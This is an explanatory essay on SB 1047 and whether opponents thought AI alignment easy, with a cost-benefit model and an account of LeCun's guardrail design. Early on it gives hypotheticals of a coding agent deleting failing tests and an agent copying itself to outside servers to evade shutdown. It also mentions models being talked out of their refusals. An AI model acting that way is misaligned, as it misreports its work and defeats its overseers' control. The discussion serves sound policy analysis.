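# Whether machine learning researchers oppose AI safety bills because they think alignment is easy

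## The bill, its opponents and the beliefs in question

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against mass casualties and damage on a similar scale. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Most are large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next piece of text and underlie today's chatbots.

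The bill divided machine learning researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio campaigned for the bill, while LeCun campaigned against it, as did the prominent researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. A common explanation is that the opponents think advanced AI will be easy to control. Whether that is right depends on what the bill required and which of several different beliefs its opponents held.

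### What the final text required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to the governor applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and the computing cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

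The bill covered a training run only if it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in the computing society magazine Communications of the ACM, wrongly gives these conditions as alternatives. The difference matters because, as computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the final wording would then no longer have covered it. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to revise the computing figures every year, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

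Most of the duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. In the protocol, the developer had to describe how it would test for dangerous capabilities, how the tests accounted for later modification of the model, and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the state attorney general the full version on request.

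The shutdown duty was narrower than its nickname, the "kill switch", suggests. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and shutting down the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer does not control copies that others have downloaded. The final text did not require anyone to shut down those copies.

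The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and to take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use or release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance each year, and a senior officer would sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general. The developer would also have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and set out plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

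Four kinds of critical harm appear in the text:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone to make or use;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
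- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The $500 million figure applies only to the two middle items. The California Legislature also excluded some harms, including harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a model that repeated a chemistry textbook.

The attorney general's office would enforce the bill and could sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to comply. It could also seek civil penalties if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable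 care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how closely it had followed the protocol, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how all this compared with what developers of similar models did.

### Amendments, votes and veto

Much of the criticism of the bill concerns earlier drafts. When *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) appeared in Fortune in July 2024, the bill still required developers to submit a certification "under penalty of perjury" to a new division of state government. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the later changes. The legislature replaced the new division with a nine-member board and moved enforcement to the attorney general. It removed the criminal penalties for perjury, narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and replaced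 a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Other changes addressed the concerns of open-weight developers, notably the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the limiting of the shutdown requirement to models a developer controls.

These changes won over some critics but not others. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was roughly halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It said the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Speaker of the State Assembly that the amendments added flexibility and clarity but left substantial problems in the bill's basic construction.

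The bill passed easily at every stage. The first Senate vote, on 21 May, was 32 to 1 according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Published counts of the later votes differ, probably because California legislators can add or change votes after the roll call, but the bill passes in all of them. For the Assembly vote on 28 August, Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 that evening, Senator Scott Wiener's office gives 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48 to 16. For the final Senate vote on 29 August, the encyclopedia article gives 30 to 9, and Wiener's office gives 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

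Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He objected to the bill's use of size and cost as proxies for danger. He argued that a small specialised model may be as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. The bill's text supports his point about small models. The agency could revise the computing threshold but could not lower the $100 million floor, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train. However, this gap does not clearly explain why large models should have been left out too.

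After the veto, Newsom appointed a committee that included Li to advise him on AI policy, according to Communications of the ACM. He signed 19 other AI bills that year, on subjects such as deepfakes and the disclosure of training data.

### The researchers on each side

In 2024 LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, which the bill would have covered. Ng had founded Google Brain, an early deep learning group, and by then ran DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, and a fund that started AI companies. Li was a Stanford professor whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures had helped set off the deep learning boom. She co-directed the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI and was reportedly building a startup. Ion Stoica taught computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and had co-founded the data and AI company Databricks.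 Li and Stoica objected mainly to the bill's effect on open models and on research outside the large firms.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm a16z, the startup incubator Y Combinator, and members of Congress including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren.

On the other side, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal, and Hinton was an emeritus professor at Toronto who had earlier worked at Google. Stuart Russell directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig taught law at Harvard. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign the bill, according to *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming*, Stanford Law School's interview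 with the law professor Mark Lemley. One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI.

Each camp accused the other of bad motives. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, mocked the bill's backers for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in extinction risk. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever it contained. Such interests are a reason to check people's arguments carefully, but they don't show what anyone believes about the technology.

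### Alignment, loss of control and misuse

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits its designers intend. For example, if a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests, a misaligned agent might delete the failing tests and leave the program broken. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to reliably align systems that are at least as capable as humans.

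Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions. An agent told to keep a service running might copy itself to outside servers so that its operators cannot stop it, and then damage the systems it has spread to. Misuse is harm from a person who directs an AI system to do damage, such as someone who has a model guide them through making a pathogen. That model may be doing exactly what its user wants. If its developer meant it to refuse, its compliance is also an alignment problem, but when a model's weights are public, a user can often train the refusals away, however well the developer aligned it.

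SB 1047 covered both misuse and loss of control but defined neither. Its third critical harm, which involves models that act with limited oversight, comes closest to loss of control, along with a reportable incident in which a model acts on its own "other than at the request of a user" in a way that raises the risk of a critical harm. The weapons and cyberattack provisions apply mainly to misuse. The bill's supporters also emphasized misuse in public. Bengio and colleagues first warned that people would turn AI against infrastructure or use it to develop weapons, then said that autonomous agents would compound the risk. Anthropic, in a passage that Kohler quotes, warned of "serious misuses" in perhaps one to three years.

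This weakens the common explanation. Even a researcher who was certain that alignment would be easy would have needed another reason to reject the bill, because a perfectly obedient model can help its user commit most of the harms on the list.

### Five beliefs that people run together

Someone who dismisses the case for a frontier AI safety bill may hold any of these beliefs:

1. Alignment is easy.
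2. Dangerous capability is far off.
3. Catastrophe is improbable for other reasons.
4. Present harms matter more.
5. This bill is badly made.

Only the first is a belief that alignment is easy. A person could hold any of the other four and still think that alignment is unsolved and perhaps very hard.

A little arithmetic separates the first three. For a catastrophe to come from loss of control by some date, systems capable of causing one must exist by then, at least one of them must be misaligned in a way that matters, and the misalignment must lead to mass harm before anyone stops it. The probability of the whole is the product of three factors:

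P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(misaligned, given capable) × P(mass harm, given both)

Suppose one hypothetical researcher puts the factors at 2, 50 and 50 percent, and another puts them at 50, 2 and 50 percent. Both estimate the risk at half of one percent, and both might well tell a reporter that it is tiny. But only the second thinks alignment is easy. The first gives it an even chance of success and thinks powerful systems are a long way off. A low overall estimate therefore does not show how hard a researcher thinks alignment is. The risk from misuse, which is calculated separately, makes this even harder to infer.

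Lemley is a fair example of doubt about capability, though he is a lawyer and not a machine learning researcher. In the Stanford Law School interview he says that people who fear rogue AI mostly confuse a system that sounds intelligent with one that is. That is a judgment about what current systems can do. It implies nothing about how a really intelligent system would behave or how hard it would be to direct. (He also describes the bill as covering all AI projects, which its thresholds rule out.)

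People can also think catastrophe improbable because they expect someone to notice a misbehaving system and switch it off, or expect defenders with their own AI to contain the damage. These views are often hard to distinguish from optimism about alignment. The column in Communications of the ACM calls it implausible that AI systems will take over because their developers failed to install kill switches, which could be a claim about the machines or about the people in charge of them.

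The belief that present harms matter more is about priorities. Lofgren complained that the bill addressed hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. Wiener replied that other bills in the same session dealt with those. His reply responds well to the charge of neglect, but is a weaker response to her separate complaint that the science of AI safety was too young to write into law.

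Many people who thought the bill was badly designed did not object to its purpose. "There are sensible proposals for AI regulations," Ng told Goldman, but he did not think this bill was one of them. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, said the aim of making developers more accountable matched his company's positions. But he said the bill was drafted with a mistaken idea of who trains large models, because public bodies and coalitions of researchers train them too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought in June that the bill came too early and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. Two months later his company, which expected serious misuse within a few years, cautiously supported the amended version.

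## How to tell whether opposition rests on thinking alignment is easy

Someone can believe that alignment is easy and oppose a safety bill for another reason. One way to check is to estimate the bill's value under that person's assumptions, then see whether the estimate changes if alignment is assumed to be harder.

Research on protection against rare disasters offers a formula for this. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, multiplied the probability of a successful attack by the loss it would cause and by the share of the risk that a security measure removes. They then subtracted the cost of the measure. For a bill like SB 1047, the corresponding benefit is:

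expected benefit = c × (m + u) × f × L

- c is the chance that the models the bill covers become dangerously capable.
- m is the chance, if they do, of a catastrophe through loss of control.
- u is the chance, if they do, of a catastrophe through misuse.
- f is the share of the expected harm that the bill averts.
- L is the loss from a catastrophe, in dollars.

By this reasoning, a person should oppose the bill if its benefit is smaller than its burden, K, which includes compliance work and the research and products that developers give up because of it.

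The term m covers both the chance of misalignment and the chance that it leads to mass harm, so someone can give m a low value without thinking alignment is easy. Setting m to zero therefore shows the largest reduction that easy alignment could make in the loss-of-control part of the sum.

How seriously someone takes a danger does not determine which remedies they support. Stewart and Mueller compared several defences against a repeat of the September 11 hijackings. Secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit while its door is open, would cost $13.5 million a year for all US airliners. They would pay for themselves if, without them, one attack would succeed every 200 years. The air marshal service cost $1.2 billion a year and would pay for itself only if there were more than two such attacks a year. Someone who took hijacking very seriously could therefore support the barriers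 and oppose the marshals.

### An invented example

Suppose that c is 0.5, m and u are each 0.01, f is 0.1 and L is $1 trillion. These numbers are invented and are not estimates of anything. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If alignment is so easy that m is zero, the benefit falls to $0.5 billion. If alignment is much harder and m is 0.05, it rises to $3 billion. Whether any of this matters depends on K:

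| Cost of the bill (K) | m = 0, benefit $0.5 billion | m = 0.01, benefit $1 billion | m = 0.05, benefit $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | worth it | worth it | worth it |
| $0.7 billion | not worth it | worth it | worth it |
| $5 billion | not worth it | not worth it | not worth it |

The difficulty of alignment determines whether the bill is justified only in the middle row. There the bill breaks even when m is 0.004, so two people who agree on everything else will disagree about the bill if one puts m above that figure and the other below it. At a cost of $0.3 billion, the misuse risk alone justifies the bill, while at $5 billion, m would have to reach 0.09 for the bill to break even.

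More generally, a person who lowers m to zero changes sides only if K lies between c × u × f × L and c × (m + u) × f × L, where m is the starting value. Outside that range, optimism about alignment doesn't determine which side the person takes, even if it is sincere and correct.

The term f, by contrast, caps the whole benefit. The chance of catastrophe cannot exceed 1, so the benefit cannot exceed f × L. If the bill would avert only one ten-thousandth of the harm, its benefit is at most $100 million even when a trillion-dollar catastrophe is certain, which is less than the lowest cost in the table. If f is near zero, the bill costs more than it is worth however high the risk is. An opponent who thinks that safety protocols will turn into paperwork is making a claim about f, and may also believe that alignment is extremely hard.

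How close f must be to zero depends on L, and the deaths of millions of people would be a far greater loss than a trillion dollars. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculated that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk could be justified, even if future generations were given no value. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

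On figures like these, even a sceptic's estimate of the risk can support a costly bill. The Forecasting Research Institute convened 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records), put it at 0.12 percent. If such a catastrophe means everyone's death, removing the risk the sceptics estimated would be worth about $12,000 per person on Jones's valuation. A bill that averted a tenth of that risk would be worth $1,200 per person, or some $47 billion to California's 39 million people, before discounting for the decades until 2100. But one state's law would probably avert far less than a tenth. If it averted a ten-thousandth, the benefit would be about $47 million. Jones's case for spending depends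 on how effective the spending is, so his result cannot show that any particular bill is worth its cost.

There are good reasons not to trust sums like these too much. Stewart and Mueller did not know the probability of an attack, so they used a break-even analysis to calculate how high it would have to be and left readers to judge whether it was that high. In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014), a law professor at Berkeley, doubted that officials who cannot estimate a risk can reliably put bounds on it. He warned that they may overlook a small chance of a very large loss because the most likely loss falls below the threshold. He also pointed to confirmation bias, which leads both supporters and sceptics of regulation to find support for what they already believe. If so, an opponent's low m may be a result of their dislike of the bill rather than its cause.

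### Why an obedient model does not settle the matter

Even if the risk from misalignment (m) is zero, the risk from misuse (u) remains, so easy alignment does not by itself refute the case for a bill that also covers misuse. Jones also distinguishes misuse from loss of control. Gilson (2026) reported that one of Jones's worst cases is the wrong people gaining the power to kill everyone, and the other is an AI wiping out humanity on its own.

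Easier alignment might make misuse more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider future AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. Someone trying to seize power with such a system would need it to carry out a long plan reliably, which a badly misaligned system might not do. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because making a model more helpful to its users also makes it more helpful to those with bad aims.

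In the invented example, suppose that better alignment cuts m to zero but raises u from 0.01 to 0.015. The bill's benefit is then $0.75 billion, which still exceeds its $0.7 billion cost. Easy alignment therefore no longer justifies opposing the bill in the one row where it had been decisive.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this trade-off is inevitable. A system aligned with everyone's interests, not only those of its owner or user, would not help one group dominate the rest. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests. If alignment includes making those refusals hold, easy alignment lowers u too. With m at zero and u at 0.002, the benefit in the example is $0.1 billion, less than any of the three costs.

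This is the best version of the argument from easy alignment, but it also requires that users fail to talk the model out of its refusals, that the developer has acceptable aims, and that nobody obtains the weights and retrains the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think publishing the weights is the form of release most open to catastrophic misuse, partly because it allows such retraining. A researcher who thinks alignment is easy and also wants weights to be public therefore needs a separate reason to think u is low.

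### Three kinds of evidence

People rarely publish their values for these terms, but readers can check the reasons they give, whether those reasons would fail if the risk were real, and what they do when the bill changes.

The first evidence to consider is the reasons a person gives. OpenAI, for example, said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the California bill created an uncertain legal environment, as Nidumolu reported for Reuters. Neither objection implies that loss of control is unlikely. Anthropic wrote that experts disagreed because AI was advancing so fast that rules were urgent, but the methods those rules would need to prescribe were still research problems. Two people could agree on the risk and still weigh those considerations differently.

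The argument someone makes in public may not be their real reason for opposing a bill. An opponent who privately thinks rogue AI is a fantasy may talk about startups because legislators care about startups. A company may talk about federal consistency because it would rather have no rules at all. Conversely, a researcher who worries mainly about the future of open models may argue about superintelligence because an interviewer asked about it.

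Even a candid researcher may not be able to say which belief leads them to oppose a bill, since these beliefs tend to come together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field called this cluster of beliefs the "controllable tool" view of AI.

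The survey is not strong evidence about the field as a whole, because only about 10 percent of the people contacted replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. The links between beliefs may also be weak, because Field drew one wherever the correlation reached 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in another. Some respondents also held both of two views that public debate treats as opposites. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, according to 77 percent, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. A researcher who calls the risks overblown may therefore still think they deserve attention.

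The counterfactual test, which avoids some of this guesswork, is whether an objection would still count against the bill if the risk that the bill's supporters fear were real. "The machines will do what we tell them" doesn't answer the concern about loss of control once m is high. "Congress should do this, not California" still counts, since a person who expects disaster may want a federal law all the more. An objection about cost also still counts, but a large enough risk can outweigh it, as the $5 billion row shows when m passes 0.09. An objection that the bill would avert nothing counts at any level of risk.

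To test whether an objection depends on alignment being easy, one has to raise m and leave c and u unchanged. If the whole risk is granted at once, the objection "Dangerous systems are decades away" also fails, but it fails because of c, which has nothing to do with alignment.

The test has a serious weakness because it classifies arguments rather than the people who make them. A researcher may offer an argument about cost that passes the test, yet find it decisive only because he thinks the risk is tiny. Another may sincerely say she opposes a bill because alignment is easy, but also have other reasons that would each be enough alone. She would still oppose the bill if someone persuaded her that alignment is hard.

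People's reactions to changes in a bill are harder to fake. Anthropic moved to cautious support of SB 1047 after it was amended. The amendments lowered K by reducing the burden on developers, without changing how dangerous AI itself was. Anthropic kept warning of serious misuse, so its earlier reservations could hardly have come from thinking the danger was small. Its remaining complaints included the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred and the ambiguous rules for auditors.

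Even so, the shift isn't conclusive, because Anthropic had proposed many of the changes itself, and a company that gets much of what it asked for has tactical reasons to respond favorably.

Continued opposition after a bill is amended reveals less about people's reasons. The House Science Committee Democrats, for instance, still objected to the bill after the amendments. People who thought the risk negligible would have kept objecting, but so would people who took the risk seriously and thought the amendments had missed the bill's main fault. A better test would use two bills of equal cost and effectiveness, one limited to loss of control and the other to misuse. If a researcher opposed only the bill on loss of control, that would be good evidence that a low m was the reason. Legislatures do not usually produce such pairs, and SB 1047 covered both dangers.

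### Objections outside the sum

Some people take their position on principle rather than by weighing costs and benefits. An opponent may hold that the state should not supervise research before anyone has been hurt, or that publishing a model's weights is a form of speech. A supporter may hold that no company may impose even a small risk of extinction on people who have not agreed to it. Farber similarly argues that in regulation generally, values such as human dignity can deserve substantial weight even though nobody can put a convincing price on them.

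It would be a mistake to treat such an objection as a very large K, because the person isn't claiming that the bill would cost billions, and a better estimate of the cost would not change their mind. Most people's principles give way when the danger is great enough, and someone who objects to prior restraint on research may accept it for smallpox. But until the danger reaches that point, they will reject amended versions of the bill as firmly as the original, so from the outside they look just like someone who thinks there is no danger.

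## Yann LeCun's design for AI with built-in guardrails

Unlike most of the bill's opponents, LeCun has published a design for AI that he thinks people could control, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would predict the outcomes of possible actions and choose those that best meet its explicit objectives. Some of these objectives would be fixed guardrails meant to rule out harmful plans.

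LeCun also harshly criticizes the way companies try to make LLMs behave. He thinks alignment is close to hopeless for LLMs but achievable for a design that does not yet fully exist.

### The six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a system of six connected modules. He called it a position paper and said that other people had already formulated almost all of its ideas. His main question was how machines could learn as efficiently as animals do, and safety was a minor theme. In a robot that fetches coffee, the modules would do the following:

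- The perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the state of the world, such as where the cup and the people are.
- The world model predicts how that state will change if the robot takes a particular action.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for better ones.
- The cost module reduces each state to a single number, which LeCun calls its energy. A higher number is worse.
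- The short-term memory stores actual and predicted states along with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task, for instance by making perception concentrate on cups and people.

The world model is the hardest part to build. LeCun wants it to learn mainly by watching video, much as babies learn that unsupported objects fall. But nobody can predict every detail of a video, and most of the details don't matter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf beside the road. LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which converts the video into a more abstract description that omits the unpredictable details, and makes its predictions using that description.

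### How the system plans

The planning procedure closely follows model-predictive control, an established method in engineering:

1. Perception estimates the current state, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that follows each action: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
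5. The actor changes the sequence to lower F, and the system repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a low-cost plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action or first few actions, then observes the result and plans again.

LeCun wants all the modules to be differentiable, which lets the system calculate how a small change in an action would affect the total cost. It can then adjust all the actions in a plan to lower the cost, often without trying alternatives at random. This works less well for abrupt choices, such as whether to turn left or right, where the system may have to search through the options.

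All of this happens before the robot moves. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards or penalties after it acts. A robot trained that way might have to bump into many people before it learned to avoid them, whereas one with a good world model and a known cost for injury could work out in advance that a collision would be bad.

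For longer tasks, the system would plan at several levels. LeCun's slides for a talk at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), give the example of a trip from his New York University office to Paris. The top level tries to reduce the distance to Paris and sets the subgoal of getting to the airport. The level below turns this into going down to the street and taking a taxi. Guardrails would apply at each level. However, LeCun's 2022 paper leaves open how the configurator, which he called the "most mysterious" part of the proposal, would learn to break a task into subgoals.

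The design also has a faster mode for familiar situations, in which a policy module chooses an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost module. The policy module learns to do this by imitating the results of earlier planning, so a guardrail can affect these actions only through the plans the module learned to copy.

### The cost equations

The cost of a state has a fixed part and a learned part. LeCun writes it as follows:

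C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, the part where guardrails belong. Each of its terms measures one thing the designers want the system to avoid or seek, such as a low battery, a dangerous temperature or human company. The weights u₁ to uₖ determine how much each term counts.

The trainable cost (TC), or critic, forecasts the intrinsic cost. The memory stores past states with the intrinsic costs that followed, and the system adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its forecast and the later cost. If people often get scalded shortly after the robot carries a full cup through a busy doorway, the critic will learn to give that situation a high cost even though nobody is hurt yet. The critic can also represent subgoals, such as reaching the coffee machine.

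LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can change it. Otherwise, he says, the system could drift uncontrollably towards bad behaviour. For example, if the robot could change how it measures injury, it could lower its cost by no longer counting injuries, and then plan as if they did not matter. The critic can change more safely because the cost it predicts is measured in a fixed way, so later experience can correct its mistakes.

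But only the individual cost terms are immutable. The configurator can change their weights so that the system concentrates on different goals at different times. LeCun warned that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the system's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. He suggested that the configurator should perhaps only change the weights, but even that can be enough to defeat a guardrail.

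### A robot fetching coffee

Suppose the robot has to carry coffee across a room and a person is standing in the way. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the direct path has a task cost of 1 and an injury cost of 1, because the robot would hit the person. A detour takes longer, so its task cost is 4, but its injury cost is 0. The robot multiplies each path's predicted injury cost by the weight given to injury, adds the task cost, and picks the path with the lower total.

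| Injury weight | Predicted injury cost on direct path | Total for direct path | Total for detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 | detour |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | direct path |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 | direct path |

The guardrail works when the injury weight is 10 and the robot predicts the injury accurately. When the weight is 2, the robot still predicts the injury correctly but hits the person anyway, because saving time counts for more. When the weight is 10 but the robot misjudges the injury cost as 0.2, it hits the person because it expects little harm. Nobody has removed the guardrail or tampered with how it measures injury in either of these failures.

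The robot takes the detour only if the weight multiplied by the predicted injury cost is more than 3. Designers could therefore make it safer by raising the weight. At a weight of 100, it would take the detour even if it underestimated the injury cost at 0.04. But if it predicted no injury at all, no weight would make it take the detour. A very high weight might also stop the robot from moving at all, because almost any movement near people carries some predicted risk.

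The designers could instead use a hard constraint, telling the robot to minimise the task cost but reject any plan with a predicted injury cost above 0.1. This rules out the direct path in all three rows of the table, however much time it would save, and there is no injury weight that someone could set too low. The robot would still take the direct path if it misjudged the injury cost as 0.05. A constraint can also rule out every available plan, so the robot needs a safe fallback, such as standing still.

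LeCun has described guardrails both as weighted costs and as hard constraints. In the equations of his 2022 paper, they are terms in a weighted sum, so a large enough benefit to the task can outweigh them. In his 2023 slides, he had the system minimise guardrail costs along with the task cost, but also said that the guardrail modules implement constraints. At a conference in July 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that the system could do nothing except accomplish its objective "subject to the guardrails". That description fits a hard constraint, at least if the system's predictions are accurate, but not a weighted sum.

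The robot may also be unsure what will happen. In his 2023 slides, LeCun allows for planning by the average outcome or by the worst one. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that someone steps into the direct path, with an injury cost of 1. The average injury cost is then 0.1, so at a weight of 10 the direct path has a total cost of 2 and the robot takes it. If the robot plans for the worst case, the total is 11 and it takes the detour. Worst-case planning is more cautious, but it covers only the possibilities that the world model includes. LeCun listed planning with an inaccurate world model among the problems still to solve, along with preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain.

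### Why he thinks LLMs are unsafe by design

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In its basic form, it has no separate module that predicts the consequences of an answer and scores them, so an engineer has nowhere to enter a penalty for injury. The user states the goal in a prompt. In his July 2025 talk, LeCun called this a very weak way to specify an objective, because what the model does with the prompt depends entirely on how its developer trained it.

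LeCun made a stronger claim in 2023, which was that LLMs are "not controllable" and that only a major redesign could fix this. He supported it with a formula. If e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1 percent chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1 percent chance.

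The argument that long answers must fail is unconvincing because its formula assumes that the risk of error is the same at every token and that the model can never recover from a mistake. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and sometimes correct their own errors in the process.

His criticism of fine-tuning is better and doesn't depend on the formula. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they liked. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun objected that the number of possible questions is infinite. Developers can train a model on the common ones, he said, but they will always miss a long tail of prompts, on which the model may suddenly fail at something basic.

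LeCun was talking about wrong answers, but the same problem affects refusals. A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request in its usual wordings may comply when someone words it in an unusual way. This is a reason to think LLMs are hard to align, and a supporter of SB 1047 could use it to argue for the bill.

LeCun proposes that chatbots instead plan an answer before putting it into words. The system would search for an abstract representation of an answer with low task and guardrail costs, and an LLM would then turn it into text. The guardrails could score factual accuracy and toxicity, for example. LeCun said that this would remove the need for fine-tuning with human feedback. But someone would still have to build a module that recognises false or toxic answers, and if it learned from examples, it could also fail on the many rare cases they didn't cover.

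LLM-based systems have also moved closer to LeCun's design since 2023. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun acknowledged that some systems have an LLM generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose the best. He called this a very primitive form of search and said such systems are no longer pure LLMs. They do some of the proposing and scoring he wants, although they work with text rather than abstract predictions about the world.

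LeCun thinks LLMs are hard to control, but he is not more worried about them mainly because he thinks they are not capable enough to do great harm and will not reach human-level intelligence. In the earlier formula, he gives c a low value for LLMs. For the more capable systems he expects to replace them, he relies on the guardrails to keep m low.

### Submission, empathy and the comparison with aircraft

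In August 2025, Hinton suggested that developers give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. The guardrails he wanted included submission to humans and empathy, along with simpler ones such as not running people over. In his 2022 paper, LeCun had already suggested that a robot's intrinsic cost could rise when nearby people were in pain and fall when they were happy.

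These guardrails are much harder to specify than a limit on temperature or force, which a sensor can measure. A cost for disobedience has to specify whom the robot should obey when two people give conflicting orders. The two guardrails can also conflict. If the owner orders the robot to hurt someone, submission favours obeying and empathy favours refusing, so the choice again depends on the weights. A robot with only the submission guardrail would follow the order, which would make it easy to misuse.

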